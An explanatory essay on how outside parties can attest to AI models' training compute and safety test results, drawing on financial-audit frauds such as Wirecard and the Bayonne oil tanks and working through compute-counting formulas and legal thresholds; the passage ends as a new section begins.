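# Third-party attestation of AI training compute and safety test results

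## What is attested, by whom, and what custody means

A third-party attestation is a signed statement that a claim about a product is true, to a stated degree of confidence, made by someone other than the product's developer or user. Companies have long bought such statements for their accounts and electrical goods. In artificial intelligence, they are needed especially for claims about how much computation was used to train a model and how the model performed in safety tests. Several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and customers, insurers and governments want test results before they trust a model with anything important. The developer has most of the records needed to check either kind of claim and usually keeps them confidential.

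A certificate might read, "Training of this model used less than 10^26 FLOP, and the model passed the following safety tests." A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The signer may have seen a spreadsheet of chip-hours that the developer's staff compiled, and may have had a few days of remote access to the model. The certificate's wording, however, suggests that the signer watched the training and tests happen.

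SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, recently agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release. It got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and it cut the scope of its assessment. These details are public only because SecureBio disclosed them. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

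### The parties

The developer trains the model and makes the claim. The compute provider owns or runs the chips, and may be a cloud company that rents them out or, as at Google, the developer itself. The attester is the person or body that issues the statement, such as an audit firm, a testing nonprofit or a government institute. The relying party is whoever acts on that statement, such as a regulator, a customer, an insurer, an investor or a foreign government.

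Compute providers matter because they keep records that the developer did not write. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider checks that notification before it releases large amounts of computing power. The board compares this to the identity checks that banks and airlines already carry out. A provider can count the chips it rented out and the hours they ran, but it will not know if the developer also rents from a second provider in another country.

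Relying parties also need different amounts of evidence. A rival government that wants protection against lying needs far more than a hospital that is choosing a model and mostly wants protection against honest error. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit supports.

### Four activities under one name

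People use "attestation", "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, so a certificate may not show which of them took place. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and give a training compute figure as an example. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. By those definitions, the sample certificate combines a verified number with an evaluated behaviour, and the signer may have done quite different work for each.

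When an outside attester runs the test, as SecureBio did, it chooses the questions, puts them to the model and scores the answers. It has first-hand knowledge of the test, but its knowledge of the model depends on the connection the developer supplied.

In a review of the developer's own tests, the developer's staff run all the tests, and an outsider reads the methods, transcripts and scores and judges whether the conclusions follow. The reviewer may never query the model. The quality of the review depends on how much unpublished material the reviewer gets, because the "system cards" that companies publish with new models often give little detail on how the companies reached their results, according to NPR.

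An audit against a standard checks whether an organisation meets a written list of requirements. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. This certification mainly concerns the company's procedures, so a company could fully follow its published framework and still release a model that does badly on someone else's test.

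In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about which hardware and software it is running, and someone far away can check the signature. The signing involves no human judgement. The statement covers only that chip and that software, so it does not show what other chips are doing or whether the software was a sensible safety test. The term can cause confusion because auditors also use "attestation" for a conclusion, such as that a model is safe or that its training stayed under a limit. Somebody still has to infer that conclusion, even when every chip in a data centre produces a signed statement.

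### The assets, and who holds them

Behind every certificate lie a few things that somebody physically or digitally holds.

| Asset | What it consists of | Usual holder | What it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and their logs | The processors, and records of which ones ran, when and for which job | Compute provider | How much computation took place, and for which model |
| Model weights and checkpoints | The numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves; checkpoints are copies saved along the way | Developer | Which model the tests concern |
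| Test questions | Prompts or tasks, with their scoring rules | Whoever wrote the test | What a pass means, and whether the developer could have trained for it |
| Transcripts and scores | The model's full answers and the marks they received | Whoever ran the test | What happened during the test |

Custody of one of these assets means holding it, or controlling it so that nobody can change or replace it without the holder's knowledge. Access is permission to see or use an asset that someone else still controls. Evidence is a record or observation that would probably have looked different if the claim were false. A party often has only one or two of the three, though people tend to assume that they come together.

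The Illinois audit gives the auditor access to records without custody of them. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the Illinois General Assembly lets the developer restrict note taking, forbid the auditor to copy, retain or remove materials, and require the review to happen on the developer's premises. These restrictions have good reasons, since a stolen copy of the weights would be a disaster. Still, an auditor working under all of them keeps only what they remember and whatever notes the developer allowed.

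A party can also have custody without access. An escrow agent can hold an encrypted copy of the weights without the key. The agent can later confirm that the file is unchanged, but cannot determine what the model does.

An attester can gain evidence without having custody of the model's weights or seeing them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how to do this with confidential computing, which uses a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a processor built to prevent the machine's owner from reading or changing the code and data inside it. The developer supplies its model, the evaluator supplies its private test questions, and both inspect the code that will run the model on the questions. Each side then learns the final result and nothing else about the other's input. The board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack a state could attempt.

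An assessor can have access to a company and still gather little evidence. Someone with a desk there and a login may spend a month reading dashboards that the developer's staff designed. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) draws this distinction in its title. It appeared after leading AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations.

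Custody can fall short in the same way. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and test it knowing exactly which model they are testing. But the file doesn't record how many operations it took to train the model. Its size gives the number of weights, but the amount of data processed during training has to come from another source. Full custody of the weights can therefore be enough to verify the test results in the sample certificate, but not the training compute.

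### FLOP and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. It is often confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand such chips would take about 39 days if they all ran at full speed throughout. No real training run does, so an attester who counts compute from records has to establish, among other things, the run's utilisation, which is the share of the peak rate it achieved.

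Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", unless shown otherwise, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The website EU Artificial Intelligence Act still lists that figure. Three American states set the threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Illinois uses the same number, and so does the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act. A model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP is therefore above the European threshold but below all three American ones, so a certificate that gives only "below the threshold" is useful only if the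 reader knows which threshold it refers to.

How a law defines training compute matters to an attester as much as the size of the threshold. All three states count both integer and floating-point operations, from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, is "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", so on a literal reading integer arithmetic would not count.

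Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do partly because a developer can estimate compute before training begins. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which sets out the reasoning behind the rule, describes cumulative compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, and acknowledges that people may understand the full range of those capabilities better only once the model is on the market. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that large training runs need a great deal of physical hardware, which is easier to find, count and withhold than data or algorithms, and that few companies have enough of it.

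Training compute is still a rough proxy, and thresholds based on it go out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. For the American threshold, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful of models above it in mid-2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's law provides for a yearly review of its definition and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, also recommends that future safety legislation look beyond computing power. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance rather than compute, counting any general-purpose model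 no more than a year behind the state of the art.

In Illinois, the compute figure is part of the definitions, and the yearly audit covers the duties that follow from them. The developer's own compute count therefore initially determines whether it is audited at all.

### Four questions for any certificate

Financial auditors break a company's accounts into the assertions that management implicitly makes by publishing them: that the assets exist and belong to the company, that nothing is missing, that the amounts are right, and that each transaction falls in the correct period. Each assertion needs its own test. Certificates about AI models can be examined the same way, using four questions.

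Identity concerns whether the asset examined is the right one, and it corresponds to existence and ownership in financial accounts. Suppose an evaluator tests a model through a connection labelled with the name of the coming release, and the developer then ships a later checkpoint under that name. The scores are genuine, but they belong to a different model from the one released. A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint, such as a hash, that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. It would expose the swap, provided that someone had tied the fingerprint to the tested model and then compared it with the released one.

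An attestation is complete only if the signer saw all the compute or test results it is meant to cover. Suppose a developer provides accurate logs for a main training run of 8×10^25 FLOP but leaves out a later round of reinforcement learning that took 3×10^25. The true total is 1.1×10^26, above the American threshold of 10^26, even though every number the attester checked was correct. Financial auditors check that recorded stock exists by tracing ledger entries to the warehouse, but to check that the ledger omits nothing, they have to start with the stock in the warehouse and trace it back to the ledger. A claim that compute stayed below a threshold always needs this second kind of check, because the evidence has to rule out compute that nobody reported. The same applies to a claim that a model "passed these tests" if the developer ran ten tests and showed the attester only seven.

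Accuracy concerns whether the records are true. If 26,000 chips ran but the log lists 20,000, an attester who multiplies the logged figures correctly will certify 8×10^25 FLOP for a run that used 1.04×10^26. A comparable error in a safety test might be a scoring program marking a cut-off answer as a refusal.

Currency, meaning whether a finding still holds, has the loosest match in accounting. The nearest assertion is cut-off, which concerns a financial year that has ended, whereas developers keep changing a model after the attester signs. A model certified at 9.5×10^25 FLOP exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP after another 6×10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, which may also change its safety scores. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically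 when any of them fails.

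## Why a certificate weakens when its issuer does not hold the asset

A certificate can fail on any of the four questions, so its worth depends on how often a failure gets past the attester. Suppose that a share p of the claims developers submit are true. The attester certifies every true claim, and certifies a false one with probability f. True certified claims then make up a share p of all submissions, and false certified claims make up (1 − p)f. The probability that a certified claim is true is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

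P(true | certified) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. With p = 0.9, a thousand submissions contain 900 true claims and 100 false ones.

| f | False claims certified | Certificates issued | P(true given certified), p = 0.9 | The same, p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 90 | 990 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
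| 0.05 | 5 | 905 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A reader who knows only that nine claims in ten are true gives each one a 0.90 probability of being true. A certificate from the attester with f = 0.9 raises that to 0.91, which is hardly worth paying for. One certificate in 19 is wrong when f = 0.5, and one in 181 when f = 0.05.

The gap between 0.91 and 0.99 looks small because most of the claims were true to begin with. A rival government might start from even odds that a developer is lying. A certificate from the weakest attester would then raise the probability that the claim is true to 0.53, and one from the strictest would raise it to 0.95.

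Real attesters also reject some true claims. If true claims pass with probability t, then pt replaces p in both places in the formula, and the attester affects the result only through the ratio f/t. An attester who rejects half of all claims at random looks strict but provides no information, because f and t are equal.

Nobody has measured f for certificates about AI models, so these values are only illustrations. No single value of f would cover every kind of false claim, because an attester may catch most honest mistakes but miss nearly every lie.

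### When the developer chooses the evidence

Suppose a developer ran ten safety tests, its model failed three, and the attester reads the results of seven. Only one of the 120 ways to pick seven tests out of ten avoids all three failures. If the attester picks at random, a false claim that the model passed everything has a 1 in 120 chance of going undetected, so f is below 0.01. If the developer picks and wants to deceive, f is 1, however carefully the attester reads the results.

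Evidence a developer selects can still reveal honest mistakes, because the developer doesn't know which records would expose them, so its selection is closer to a random draw. But this evidence offers little protection against a developer that knows what to leave out.

Beyond choosing records, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues note. Control over publication alone is enough to raise f. If three attesters each independently pass a false claim half the time, a developer that may hire all three and publish only the best result gets at least one certificate for its false claim with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. With p = 0.9, the published certificate is worth 0.91, compared with 0.95 for a certificate from any one of those attesters hired alone.

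Financial dependence can also weaken a certificate. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough to depend financially on the companies they assess. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their own pollution auditors.

Collecting several weak certificates helps a relying party only if the attesters' errors are at least partly independent. If two attesters each have f = 0.5 and err independently, both pass a false claim only a quarter of the time, and their joint certificate is worth 0.97. If both work from the same spreadsheet of chip-hours, a false entry that fools one will probably fool the other. In the extreme case, where it always does, the second certificate adds nothing, and the pair is worth 0.95, the same as either alone. Ten more attesters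 using that spreadsheet would not change the figure. Only an attester with another source, such as the compute provider's own records, could lower the combined f.

Custody should help with all of this, since an attester who holds the asset can choose what to examine and when. The history of warehousing and finance is a useful check on that expectation, because both industries have long relied on outside custodians and courts have examined the failures in detail.

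### Oil and metal in other people's warehouses

Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining Corporation, run by Tino De Angelis, traded vegetable oil in New Jersey in the early 1960s. Its suppliers and lenders took receipts from a warehouse company owned by American Express as security for the credit they gave Allied. The New York Court of Appeals described the arrangement in *Procter & Gamble Distributing Co. v. Lawrence American Field Warehousing Corp* (1965). Allied leased storage tanks at Bayonne and sublet them to the warehouse company, which operated as an independent custodian. Procter & Gamble shipped 9,206,740 pounds of soybean oil there. In March and April 1963 it got five receipts for the oil, worth $1,013,075, followed by month-end statements indicating that the oil was still in storage.

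Allied went bankrupt that November. When the receipt holders asked for their oil, the warehouse company had none. *The Emerging Pattern of Field Warehouse Litigation* (Broude, 1968) reports that the tanks held mostly soap stock, fish oil and water. The company could not establish whether the oil had never reached the tanks or had later been removed. De Angelis had also stolen blank receipts and forged his own, according to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*. He later received a 20-year sentence. The brokerage Ira Haupt & Co., which had lent Allied large sums against such receipts, also went bankrupt, according to a court record on Leagle.

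This attester had formal custody of the asset, which most AI attesters lack, but Broude's account of how "field warehousing" usually worked shows how little that could mean. The borrower leased part of its own premises to the warehouse company for a nominal rent, and the company fenced off the area and put up signs. The company's on-site manager was normally the borrower's own stock clerk, nominally on leave, because he knew the goods best. The company therefore relied for its knowledge of the stock on a man whose career was with the borrower.

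The Bayonne tanks failed on identity, one of the four questions. They existed and held liquid, but it was the wrong liquid. Measuring only the level would not have revealed this, but a sample from the right depth would have.

The month-end statements are an example of certificates that share one source. A lower appellate court, quoted by Broude, noted that they were not physical inventories. As far as the court could tell, the warehouse company had copied them from unverified book entries, so they were no more reliable than the original receipts. Procter & Gamble had several documents from an issuer with a famous parent, but together they gave it about as much assurance as the first one alone.

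Procter & Gamble won its case. The Court of Appeals held the warehouse company liable for the full market value of the oil because the company had issued receipts and could not explain the loss. A false certificate can therefore still be worth something if the issuer has to pay for being wrong and has the money to do so. But the warehouse company was itself bankrupt by the time of the suit, according to Broude, and the five other plaintiffs had settled with American Express.

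In the Chinese port of Qingdao, several parties held receipts for the same metal. Chen Jihong's company, Dezheng Resources, stored aluminium, alumina and copper there and at nearby Penglai, and borrowed against them. GTR's *Qingdao fraud probe ends with jail term* reports that a court found the company had raised 12.3 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) on fake receipts or certificates between November 2012 and May 2014. It raised another 3.6 billion yuan from 13 banks by pledging the same cargoes repeatedly. The court sentenced Chen to 23 years in prison and fined the company just over 3 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Dezheng Founder Gets 23 Years in Prison Over Port Forgery Scandal* (2018).

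The forged receipts were inaccurate, but the repeated pledges are more instructive because the metal was real. A bank that sent someone to weigh it would have found the right metal in the right quantity. But the bank needed a complete list of everyone else with a claim on the metal, which no inspection could supply. Two AI attesters could be misled in a similar way. If a developer has two models just under a legal threshold, it can tell each model's attester that a disputed block of chip-hours belongs to the other model. Both attesters will then certify compliance unless they compare what the developer told them.

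It is less clear how Dezheng obtained the duplicate receipts. The journalists Burton and Wong reported during the investigation that the authorities were looking at a Dezheng affiliate that managed logistics in one of the port's bonded zones. If the receipts came through that affiliate, the borrower was nearly its own custodian. A litigation specialist told GTR that digital receipts would not stop this kind of fraud, because it probably involved collusion with employees of the port or its agents.

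### Wirecard's trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large profits from business that partner firms supposedly handled for it in Asia. Much of the cash was supposed to be in escrow accounts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, controlled by a trustee named Citadelle. Wirecard's auditor, EY, asked Citadelle to confirm the balances.

In March 2016 Citadelle's director truthfully wrote to EY that his firm had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015, although the accounts showed about €150 million. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that when EY asked Wirecard to clear the matter up, Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the trustee had meant "direct cash" rather than "trustee cash", and predicted that a second confirmation would arrive. It came the same day, for the full €150 million.

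Between 2016 and 2018, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee instead of asking OCBC, according to City A.M.'s *EY told Wirecard that KPMG audit 'risked misinterpretation'*. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws and said it was legally required to go through the trustee. The Wirecard executive Oliver Bellenhaus testified that in later years he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name, which Citadelle then passed on to EY. By his account, EY received the evidence from an outside party, as it should, but someone inside the audited company had written it.

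Another accounting firm, KPMG, found the same gap four years later when it looked for proof of the payments that Wirecard's partners had supposedly made from 2016 to 2018 (*Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation*, 2020). It could trace €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. It had only the trustee's balance confirmations, and no bank statements, for around €1 billion in the escrow accounts. Nearly all the documents that Wirecard supplied were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate, and KPMG received no evidence that anyone at Wirecard had checked the trustee's reliability before appointing it. KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenues existed.

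Six days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) presented the revenues as verified for the purposes of an annual audit and listed balance confirmations from partners and trustees among the documents the company had supplied. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing. It collapsed a week later, and about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

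Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported that former chief executive Markus Braun, who maintains his innocence, is on trial with two other former managers and that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. The presiding judge said in September that no sign had emerged at trial that the partner business ever existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

This was a failure of accuracy. The trustee confirmed large balances in escrow accounts that, according to the Singapore police, it did not maintain. EY and the trustee both relied on documents that Wirecard could influence, so although they looked like two separate checks, the second did very little to lower f in the formula.

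### Assets without debts

A certificate can also mislead when everything in it is true. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, other exchanges tried to reassure customers with "proof of reserves" reports, in which an outside firm checks that the exchange has the digital assets it claims. Kraken reported $19 billion in bitcoin and ether, and Crypto.com reported that it backed its customers' assets one-to-one, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector's Reserve Reports Can't Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023).

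The watchdog was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets and enforces auditing standards for public companies in the United States. Its investor-protection staff warned in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) that the procedures behind such reports probably leave out what the exchange owes. An exchange with $10 billion in assets is solvent if it owes customers $9 billion and insolvent if it owes them $12 billion. A count of the assets fails on completeness because it omits these debts, so it gives the same result in both cases.

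The PCAOB staff also pointed out that the count describes a single moment, so an exchange could borrow assets for it and return them the next day. In one common type of engagement, the exchange's management decides which procedures the outside firm will carry out, and the firm reports only what it found. Management also decides whether to publish the result. A reader therefore could not have told from the reports whether the named exchanges were short of funds, though none of this shows that they were. Mazars, one provider of these reports, paused its work for all cryptocurrency clients within weeks of Binance hiring it, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies*.

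The closest equivalent for AI is probably a compute certificate based on a perfectly accurate log of only one of the developer's clusters.

### Asking the custodian, and arriving unannounced

Financial regulators have responded to failures like these with rules about who requests evidence and who handles it before it reaches the auditor. PCAOB's *AS 2310* covers "confirmation", in which an auditor asks an outside party to verify a figure. It applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and replaced a standard that was more than 30 years old. Under the new standard, the auditor chooses the items to confirm, sends each request directly to the outside party and receives the reply directly from them. If a reply goes to anyone else first, the auditor must ask for it again. For cash held by third parties, the auditor must either confirm the balance or obtain evidence by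 directly accessing the records of a knowledgeable outside party.

Several of the more detailed provisions also matter for AI. The PCAOB notes that a blank form, on which the outsider fills in the figure, may give more reliable evidence than a form that states the figure and asks for agreement, although fewer people reply. An auditor who knows of reasons why the outsider might be biased must consider them when choosing whom to ask. The auditor should also consider asking the same outsider about loans and guarantees, a check on completeness that a proof-of-reserves report lacks. The auditor may not send requests through an intermediary if the company could override the intermediary's safeguards.

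AS 2310 is an American standard and did not govern the audits of Wirecard. It also leaves room for judgement on the point that mattered in that case, since an auditor could argue that a trustee is a knowledgeable source. But an auditor following it would have had to investigate the denial of March 2016 as a discrepancy, and would have had trouble justifying a decision to accept the company's own explanation. An attester checking training compute could use almost the same procedure. The attester would ask the cloud provider to fill in the developer's total usage on a blank form, ask about other accounts the developer controls, and receive the answer directly from the provider.

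The custody rule for American investment advisers goes further by separating whoever manages an asset from whoever holds it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission strengthened the rule after a series of cases accusing advisers of stealing or misusing clients' money. As SEC (2010) explains in *Custody of Funds or Securities of Clients by Investment Advisers*, an adviser with control over client assets must generally keep them with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or a registered broker-dealer. The custodian sends account statements directly to clients at least every quarter, so clients can check them against what the adviser has told them.

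An independent accountant also verifies the assets once a year by "actual examination". According to SEC guidance on the rule, the accountant chooses the date and gives no warning. The date must also be irregular from year to year, according to the rule text quoted by COMPLY. It is much harder to borrow assets for the examination without knowing the date. If the custodian is the adviser or a related company, the SEC also requires a report on the custodian's internal controls from an accountant whom the PCAOB inspects. The same overlap exists in AI when a developer owns its data centres.

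Before 2010, advisers could send clients their account statements themselves if they accepted a surprise examination. Some commenters wanted to keep that option to protect clients' privacy. The SEC decided that the benefit of having custodians deliver statements directly substantially outweighed the loss of confidentiality, and that contracts could restrict what custodians did with the information. It also conceded that no set of rules would prevent all fraud. AI developers also cite confidentiality when they argue against sharing records with outsiders, but leaked model weights could do far more damage than a leaked account statement.

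Surprise examinations exist because a separate custodian is not enough. Allied's creditors had one, but inspections of the tanks did not reveal the water in them. Wirecard supposedly had one too, but its auditor did not ask the bank. Inspection alone is just as weak, because an inspector who does not control the asset between visits cannot tell whether it was there last week. Custody strengthens a certificate only when somebody independent also inspects what the custodian has, at a time and in a way the owner does not choose. Escrow of model weights and sealed sets of test questions are attempts to combine custody with independent inspection in AI.

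According to Brundage and colleagues, the most rigorous AI auditing today reaches only the first of the four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

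A tonne of copper in a locked warehouse cannot also be in another one, which is why possession mattered so much to Dezheng's lenders. Model weights are a file that can be copied, and a custodian who holds one copy has no control over the others. The developer can go on fine-tuning another copy while the custodian guards the original. Custody therefore helps confirm that the released model is the stored one, because anyone can compare the two files, but it cannot show that no other version is in use.

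Copying has advantages too. An attester can test a duplicate while the model stays in service, whereas a bank that seizes collateral stops the borrower from using it. A cryptographic commitment also lets the attester check that a file is exactly the one committed to, and nothing comparable exists for a tank of oil.

The comparison fits training compute even less well. An auditor who doubts a warehouse receipt can open the tank, but once a training run has finished, the chips look the same whether they performed 9×10^25 operations or 2×10^26. An attester can then only infer the number of operations from the logs, checkpoints, final weights and electricity bill that the run leaves behind. The attester therefore has to watch the run as it happens, or preserve enough evidence to reconstruct it later.

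The frauds at Bayonne and Wirecard came to light because somebody wanted the oil or the money, but nobody asks a developer to hand over 10^26 operations. A false compute certificate could therefore stand for years without anyone suffering a loss they could trace to it, so a relying party can learn very little about an attester's f from a clean record.

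## How training compute is counted from a developer's records

An attester who arrives after a training run has to work out the number of operations from the developer's records. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) and the European Commission's guidance to developers (2025) describe the same two ways to do this. One starts from the model's size and the amount of training data, and the other from the chips used.

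### Two formulas

The formula based on the model's architecture is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. A token is a word or part of a word.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model predicts the next token, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. A backward pass then works out how each weight should change, using two calculations that are each about the same size as the prediction. One finds how the error depends on the weights, and the other carries the error signal back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations, which matches the 2:1 ratio of backward to forward operations that Sevilla and colleagues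 report.

Both inputs are easy to get wrong. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so an attester who used the total in the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 18. D counts every pass over the data, so it can be much larger than the dataset. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trains a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

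The hardware formula is:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

The chip maker publishes the peak rate. Utilisation is much harder to establish, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at around 30–50%.

### One run counted both ways

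Suppose a developer says that it trained a model on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak rate of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

20,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2×10^25 FLOP

The developer also says that the model has 4×10^11 parameters, all used on every token, and that it trained on 2.5×10^13 tokens:

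6 × 4×10^11 × 2.5×10^13 = 6×10^25 FLOP

The two results are within 3% of each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that regulators require both figures for this reason. The attester can also check whether the architecture figure implies a realistic utilisation of the chips. At full utilisation, the declared chips could have performed 1.54×10^26 operations, so the architecture figure implies a utilisation of 39%, which is plausible. If the developer had understated the training data as 10^13 tokens, the implied utilisation would be 16%, and the attester would ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

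The hardware figure depends heavily on utilisation:

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Extra chip-time that would take the total to 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.6×10^25 | 117% |
| 40% | 6.2×10^25 | 63% |
| 50% | 7.7×10^25 | 30% |
| 65% | 1.0×10^26 | None |

At 40% utilization, the model would cross the American threshold of 10^26 if the developer had used about 63% more chip-time than it declared. That could mean another 12,500 H100s over the same 90 days, or the same 20,000 chips for another 56 days. Comparing the two formulas would not reveal the extra chip-time if the developer left a whole stage of training out of both its chip logs and its token count, because the two figures would still agree. The comparison is a good test of accuracy, but it tests completeness only if the chip-hours and the token count come from different people.

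### What counts as training

The attester first needs to know which operations count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official answer. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, especially any that directly updated its parameters. The Commission says a complete list of what to count isn't feasible because training methods change too quickly.

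Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, can add substantially to the compute total. If the data is not publicly accessible, the European Commission wants developers to count the computation used to generate it, including for samples they discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. If the model being trained also generated the samples, and it has N parameters, it uses about 2N operations to generate each token and 6N to train on one. For samples of L tokens each, the total is 100 × 2NL + 10 × 6NL = 260NL, of which training accounts for only 60NL. An attester who applied 6ND to the training tokens would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

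Reinforcement learning uses compute in a similar way, because the model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from their scores. It was once a small part of total training compute, and developers still publish little about it. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 model went to training after the main run, and say they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

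Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the guidelines, the developer need not count the compute used to train the stronger model, but should count the compute used to generate the outputs if they are private. When the stronger model belongs to another company, the developer may not know how many operations each output took.

Discarded runs are harder to classify. The Commission excludes compute used for exploratory research that contributed only knowledge, and for failed attempts to generate synthetic data. But if a developer starts its final run from the weights of an abandoned one, the compute used to produce those weights counts. Chip-hour logs look the same in both cases, so an attester would have to trace the final model back through its checkpoints rather than rely on the developer's "exploratory" label.

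Developers must also count the compute they use for fine-tuning before release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that fine-tunes the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the worked example, that company could use almost 2.1×10^25 FLOP without reaching the threshold.

Under the guidelines, an operation counts the same in any number format. An H100's peak rate in an 8-bit format is about twice its 16-bit rate, so an attester who uses the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run will report about half the true compute, assuming the same utilisation.

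The count can also be lower than the number of operations the chips performed. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recompute them when needed, and the Commission does not require them to count this repeated work. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations to the usual 6, so the chips in the worked example could have performed 8.2×10^25 operations for a training compute of 6.2×10^25. An attester working from hardware counters would need to know how much work was repeated.

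### The permitted error

Providers may use any method as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions. In the worked example, the true value could therefore be from 4.3×10^25 to 8.0×10^25. The margin matters most near a threshold. A developer could report 8×10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold of 10^25, when the true total was 1.04×10^25, and still be within the permitted error. An attester should therefore certify a range, and should not certify "below the threshold" if that range includes the threshold.

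The European Commission sensibly allows this margin because developers sometimes have to make the estimate before training finishes. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Once the run is over, the developer should know its chip-hours to well within 30%, and an attester could reasonably insist on a narrower range.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026. It promised to review them when experience or technology made that necessary. In May 2026 its website still had the original text from July 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the changes did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

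Those duties still depend on providers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such declarations, including those on compute use.

### The evidence and who controls it

An attester might ask for any of the following records, but could use most of them to answer only one or two of the four questions about identity, completeness, accuracy and currency.

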